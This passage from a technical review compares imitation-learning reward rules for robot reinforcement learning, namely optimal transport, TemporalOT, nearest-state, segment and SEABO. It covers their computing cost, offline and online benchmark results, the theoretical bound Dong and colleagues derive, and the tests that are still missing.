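The fourth, the segment rule, cuts the demonstration into as many consecutive pieces as the agent's trajectory has steps, and searches only the piece $\Gamma_i$ that belongs to step $i$:

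$$r_i = -\min_{j \in \Gamma_i} c(x_i, y_j)$$

If the robot arm takes 100 steps and the demonstration has 250 images, the first 50 pieces contain three images each and the other 50 contain two. If the demonstration has only 80 images, each of the arm's first 80 states is matched to one expert image, and the last 20 are all matched to the expert's final image. When the two trajectories are equally long, the rule compares them step by step.

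Neither simple reward depends on what the agent does later, except that the segment rule requires the episode's length. Both therefore avoid the transport reward's credit-assignment error.

The rules also differ in computing time. The table assumes that both trajectories have $T$ steps, each state has $d$ coordinates, and TemporalOT's windows have length $k_c$.

| Rule | Time grows like | State comparisons for $T = 1{,}000$ |
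|---|---|---|
| Transport | $T^2 d$ | 1,000,000 |
| TemporalOT | $T^2(d + k_c)$ | 1,000,000 |
| Nearest state, checking every pair | $T^2 d$ | 1,000,000 |
| Nearest state, with a k-d tree | $T\log T + Td$ | far fewer, if $d$ is small |
| Segment | $Td$ | 1,000 |

A k-d tree sorts the expert's states into nested regions, so a search can skip most of them. TemporalOT's band saves no time, because the program still computes the whole matrix and gives the forbidden entries a very high cost.

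With one demonstration, the time saved hardly matters because transport labelling takes only a minute or two. But the program solves a separate transport problem for each demonstration. With 20 demonstrations on a large maze dataset, labelling took 48 minutes with transport and 58 minutes with TemporalOT, while training the agent took 20 minutes.

### Results on fixed datasets

Dong and colleagues used 23 D4RL datasets and took the episode with the highest true return in each as the demonstration. They trained implicit Q-learning (IQL) on each set of rewards with ten random seeds, using the cosine cost on the original states. They also trained ReBRAC, a stronger algorithm that penalises departures from the recorded actions. The table gives total scores.

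| Rewards | IQL, locomotion (9 datasets) | IQL, robot hand (8) | IQL, mazes (6) | Tuned ReBRAC, locomotion (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 709 | 148 | 390 | 796 |
| Transport | 662 | 137 | 385 | 752 |
| TemporalOT | 695 | 140 | 383 | 759 |
| Nearest state | 679 | 129 | 404 | 758 |
| Segment | 709 | 134 | 384 | 759 |

The simple rules are clearly competitive with transport, but the ranking among the four is fragile. On locomotion with IQL, the segment rule leads transport by 47 points, and 39 of those come from the replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, where transport scored 66 and 54. *SEABO* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) had reported 85 and 66 for the same transport method. With those scores, transport's total would be 693, ahead of the nearest-state reward but still behind the segment rule. The two experiments used different training settings, so the earlier scores can't directly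 replace the later ones, but they show how much the comparison depends on the transport baseline.

The cost function matters just as much. Dong and colleagues tested a second one, Euclidean distance, in an appendix that repeats the IQL runs. With it, transport scored highest on locomotion at 698, followed by the nearest-state reward at 692, the segment rule at 691 and TemporalOT at 660. They describe Euclidean distance as generally worse. On locomotion, it lowered the scores of TemporalOT and the segment rule but raised transport's by 36 points.

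With ReBRAC, the four rules score within 7 points of each other. Dong and colleagues tried 25 combinations of two settings for each reward and dataset and reported the best result, which tends to shrink the differences between rewards. With the default settings, the nearest-state reward scored 748, TemporalOT 731 and transport 729. The segment rule scored 680 because it failed almost completely on one HalfCheetah dataset.

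All four rules also fall about 40 points short of the true rewards, mostly on the HalfCheetah datasets. This is partly because the demonstrations are mediocre. The best episode in the medium HalfCheetah data scores only 45, and all four rules reward the agent for copying the demonstration, which gives it little incentive to go faster. ReBRAC reached 66 on that dataset with the true rewards, and between 44 and 51 with the four imitation rewards.

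The nearest-state reward doesn't always work well offline. With TD3+BC, an older algorithm, it scored 35 on Hopper's replay data, where transport scored 90. The robot-hand results are weak evidence about any of the rules, because scores vary widely between seeds and behaviour cloning also scored 129.

A practical advantage of the simple rules is that they performed about equally well with two settings of the exponential that squashes the rewards. Transport, by contrast, is known to perform worse on every locomotion dataset with the gentler setting, so Dong and colleagues used the sharper setting for transport and TemporalOT and the gentler one for the simple rules.

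### Nearest transitions

Lyu and colleagues had already used a nearest-neighbour reward two years earlier. Their method, SEABO, joins each state, action and next state into one vector, finds the closest such vector in the demonstration with a k-d tree, and turns the Euclidean distance $\delta$ into the reward

$$r = \alpha\, e^{-\beta \delta / |A|}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of action coordinates. If the demonstration has no actions, the method compares pairs of successive states. It needs only single transitions, so it also works on a dataset of fragments, whereas transport needs whole trajectories. Labelling a million transitions took about a minute on ordinary processors.

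The table gives total scores with IQL, one demonstration and five seeds for SEABO.

| Benchmark | True rewards | Transport | SEABO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, with the expert's actions | 692 | 676 | 713 |
| Locomotion, states only | 692 | 686 | 708 |
| Mazes | 378 | 384 | 401 |
| Robot hand | 116 | 122 | 154 |

Nearly all the lead on the robot hand comes from one pen-twirling dataset, where both methods' scores varied a lot between seeds. On locomotion, SEABO beat transport on eight of nine datasets, even without actions.

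This supports the claim that learning from a fixed dataset doesn't require a transport plan. But the test is less controlled than Dong and colleagues' because Lyu and colleagues also changed the cost function and compared transitions, whereas the standard transport method compares single states. A transport reward computed from the same transitions with the same Euclidean distance might have performed as well. SEABO also requires careful tuning of the constant $\beta$, since performance fell when it was too small or too large.

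### Learning by trial and error

The results differ when the agent has to collect its own data. Dong and colleagues used the same nine Meta-World tasks that Fu and colleagues used to introduce TemporalOT, with two demonstrations, five seeds and a million steps of practice. The table gives the sum of the nine success rates in percent, so a perfect agent would score 900.

| Reward | Summed success rate |
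|---|---|
| Sparse task reward | 188 |
| Nearest state | 0 |
| Transport | 392 |
| Segment | 413 |
| Segment, smoothed | 440 |
| TemporalOT | 450 |

Agents trained with the nearest-state reward never succeeded on any task. Every episode in these tasks has a fixed length, so the segment rule compares the two trajectories step by step. This makes the rewards fluctuate within an episode, and the smoothed version averages them over neighbouring steps with a Gaussian filter.

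The segment rule beat transport on all nine tasks even without smoothing, but on seven of them by about two points or less. TemporalOT's lead over transport also comes mainly from two tasks, locking a door and carrying a basketball to a hoop. Transport's results on both tasks varied widely between seeds.

In the original experiments, TemporalOT led plain transport with the same discount factor by 230 points on this scale. In the new runs, the lead shrank to 58 because plain transport improved and TemporalOT got worse. Dong and colleagues had to record new demonstrations for seven of the nine tasks and noticed that the expert policies sometimes performed poorly. The lead changed so much between the two studies that the 10-point gap between TemporalOT and the smoothed segment rule is weak evidence that either method is better.

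### Why the nearest-state reward fails online

The demonstration begins with the arm at rest, so an arm that stays in that position is close to an expert state at every step and earns almost the highest possible nearest-state reward. If it moves, it will probably reach positions unlike any in the demonstration and lose reward. Similarly, the stalled agent in the three-state example had a perfect score. Dong and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the reward credits matching the wrong phase of the task, such as its beginning, but they do not test it separately.

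This flaw doesn't show up when the agent learns from a fixed dataset. The recorded robots are already moving, and an offline algorithm stays close to the recorded actions, so the agent can hardly learn to stand still. The reward only has to rank the behaviours in the data. This probably explains how the nearest-state reward could get the best score in the mazes, even though a robot that never left the start would also match an expert state perfectly.

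Whether the transport computation is needed also depends on the type of task. When Dadashi and colleagues reduced their greedy method to a nearest-state reward, online performance fell significantly on only three of their six tasks. In locomotion, the states include velocities, so the state of a robot standing still is not much like that of one running.

### What the bound proves

Dong and colleagues also derive a bound for the offline case. Let $R(s,a)$ be the average transport reward for a state and action over all trajectories that contain them, and $J(\pi)$ the discounted return of a policy under $R$. Let $\rho$ be the share of recorded visits to $(s,a)$ where the transport reward and the nearest-state reward $r_{\min}$ differ. The stated theorem is

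$$J(\pi_{\text{OT}}) - J(\pi_{\min}) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\bigl[\rho\,(R - r_{\min})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\min}\bigl[\rho\,(R - r_{\min})\bigr] - \alpha D\Bigr) + \text{sampling error}$$

The left side is how much better the policy trained on transport rewards can do than the one trained on nearest-state rewards. The first average is over the state-action pairs that the data-collecting policy visits, and the second is over those that the nearest-state policy visits. $D$ measures how far the nearest-state policy departs from the data, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty for doing so.

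If both rewards are on the same scale, $r_{\min}$ is never below $R$, because no matched expert state can be closer than the nearest one. The nearest-state reward therefore overrates states by $r_{\min} - R$. The bound is small if the learned policy does not favor states that the reward overrates more than those in the data, but an online agent that settles in its starting position does favor such states.

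The theorem assumes a deterministic environment with a finite number of states and actions. $J$ measures closeness to the expert, so a small bound does not guarantee that the agent succeeds at the task.

The proof also contains an extra term of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that the stated theorem leaves out. Rewards here are at most 1, so no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The missing term is therefore as large as the biggest possible gap in return between two policies, and the bound is informative only if the other terms sum to a negative number. Dong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this step is crude and could be improved. The theorem helps explain when the nearest-state reward might be enough, but the evidence that it often is comes from the experiments.

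### More demonstrations

In another offline test, Dong and colleagues used 1, 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations, keeping the best-matching one for each episode. On average over all the datasets, the segment rule and TemporalOT outperformed transport and the nearest-state reward at every number of demonstrations. They also kept their performance as the number grew, while the other two got worse.

Dong and colleagues argue that without time order, more demonstrations offer more ways to match a state to the wrong phase of the task. This explanation must be incomplete, because each episode still gets all its rewards from one demonstration. The quality of the demonstrations may also contribute. They are the episodes with the highest true returns, so the twentieth is worse than the first, and an agent may earn high rewards by copying the twentieth.

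The decline also does not appear everywhere. Lyu and colleagues reported that on the nine locomotion datasets, going from one demonstration to ten raised transport's total from 686 to 694 and SEABO's from 713 to 716.

### Where a plan can still help

Unlike a transport plan, the segment rule assumes that the agent keeps pace with the expert. Suppose an expert walks by alternating between two poses, giving the demonstration 0, 1, 0, 1. One agent walks equally well but starts on the other foot, and another stands still. The table gives the average cost per step, using single-frame costs and a band of one step for TemporalOT.

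| Agent | Nearest state | Segment | Transport | TemporalOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 (starts on the other foot) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (stands still) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The nearest-state reward gives the two agents the same score, and the segment rule gives the motionless agent a higher score. Both transport rules correctly score the walking agent higher. The marginal constraints lower the motionless agent's score because it never visits pose 1, while the plan can match the walking agent's steps to the right poses.

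As in this example, a transport plan beat a step-by-step comparison in the experiments with FOCUS, the method that differentiates through a simulator. The segment rule's strong results on the offline locomotion data are therefore surprising, since two good runners rarely stay in step for hundreds of frames. A control with the segments shuffled would show whether time order was responsible for those results.

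Dong and colleagues' online tests also never tested the assumption about pace, because the agent's and expert's episodes were always the same length. If a demonstration of the 175-step basketball task were four times faster, the segment rule would require the arm to keep up with the expert for 44 steps and then hold the final pose. TemporalOT also performs poorly on fast demonstrations, but nobody has compared the four rules on them.

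The distances were also simple. The offline tests used the original states, and the online tests followed the set-up of Fu and colleagues, which uses a frozen ImageNet encoder. Neither used an encoder trained for the task, such as one based on human rankings or on the number of steps between states. Better features could make the nearest-state reward more competitive, but it would still reward an arm that stays at the start.

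The comparison that would best isolate the transport plan is also missing. In their appendix, Dong and colleagues define a rule that takes the nearest expert state within $w$ steps of the current one, but they report no results for it. The rule has the same band as TemporalOT but no marginal constraints, so testing the two online with the same costs would measure what those constraints contribute.
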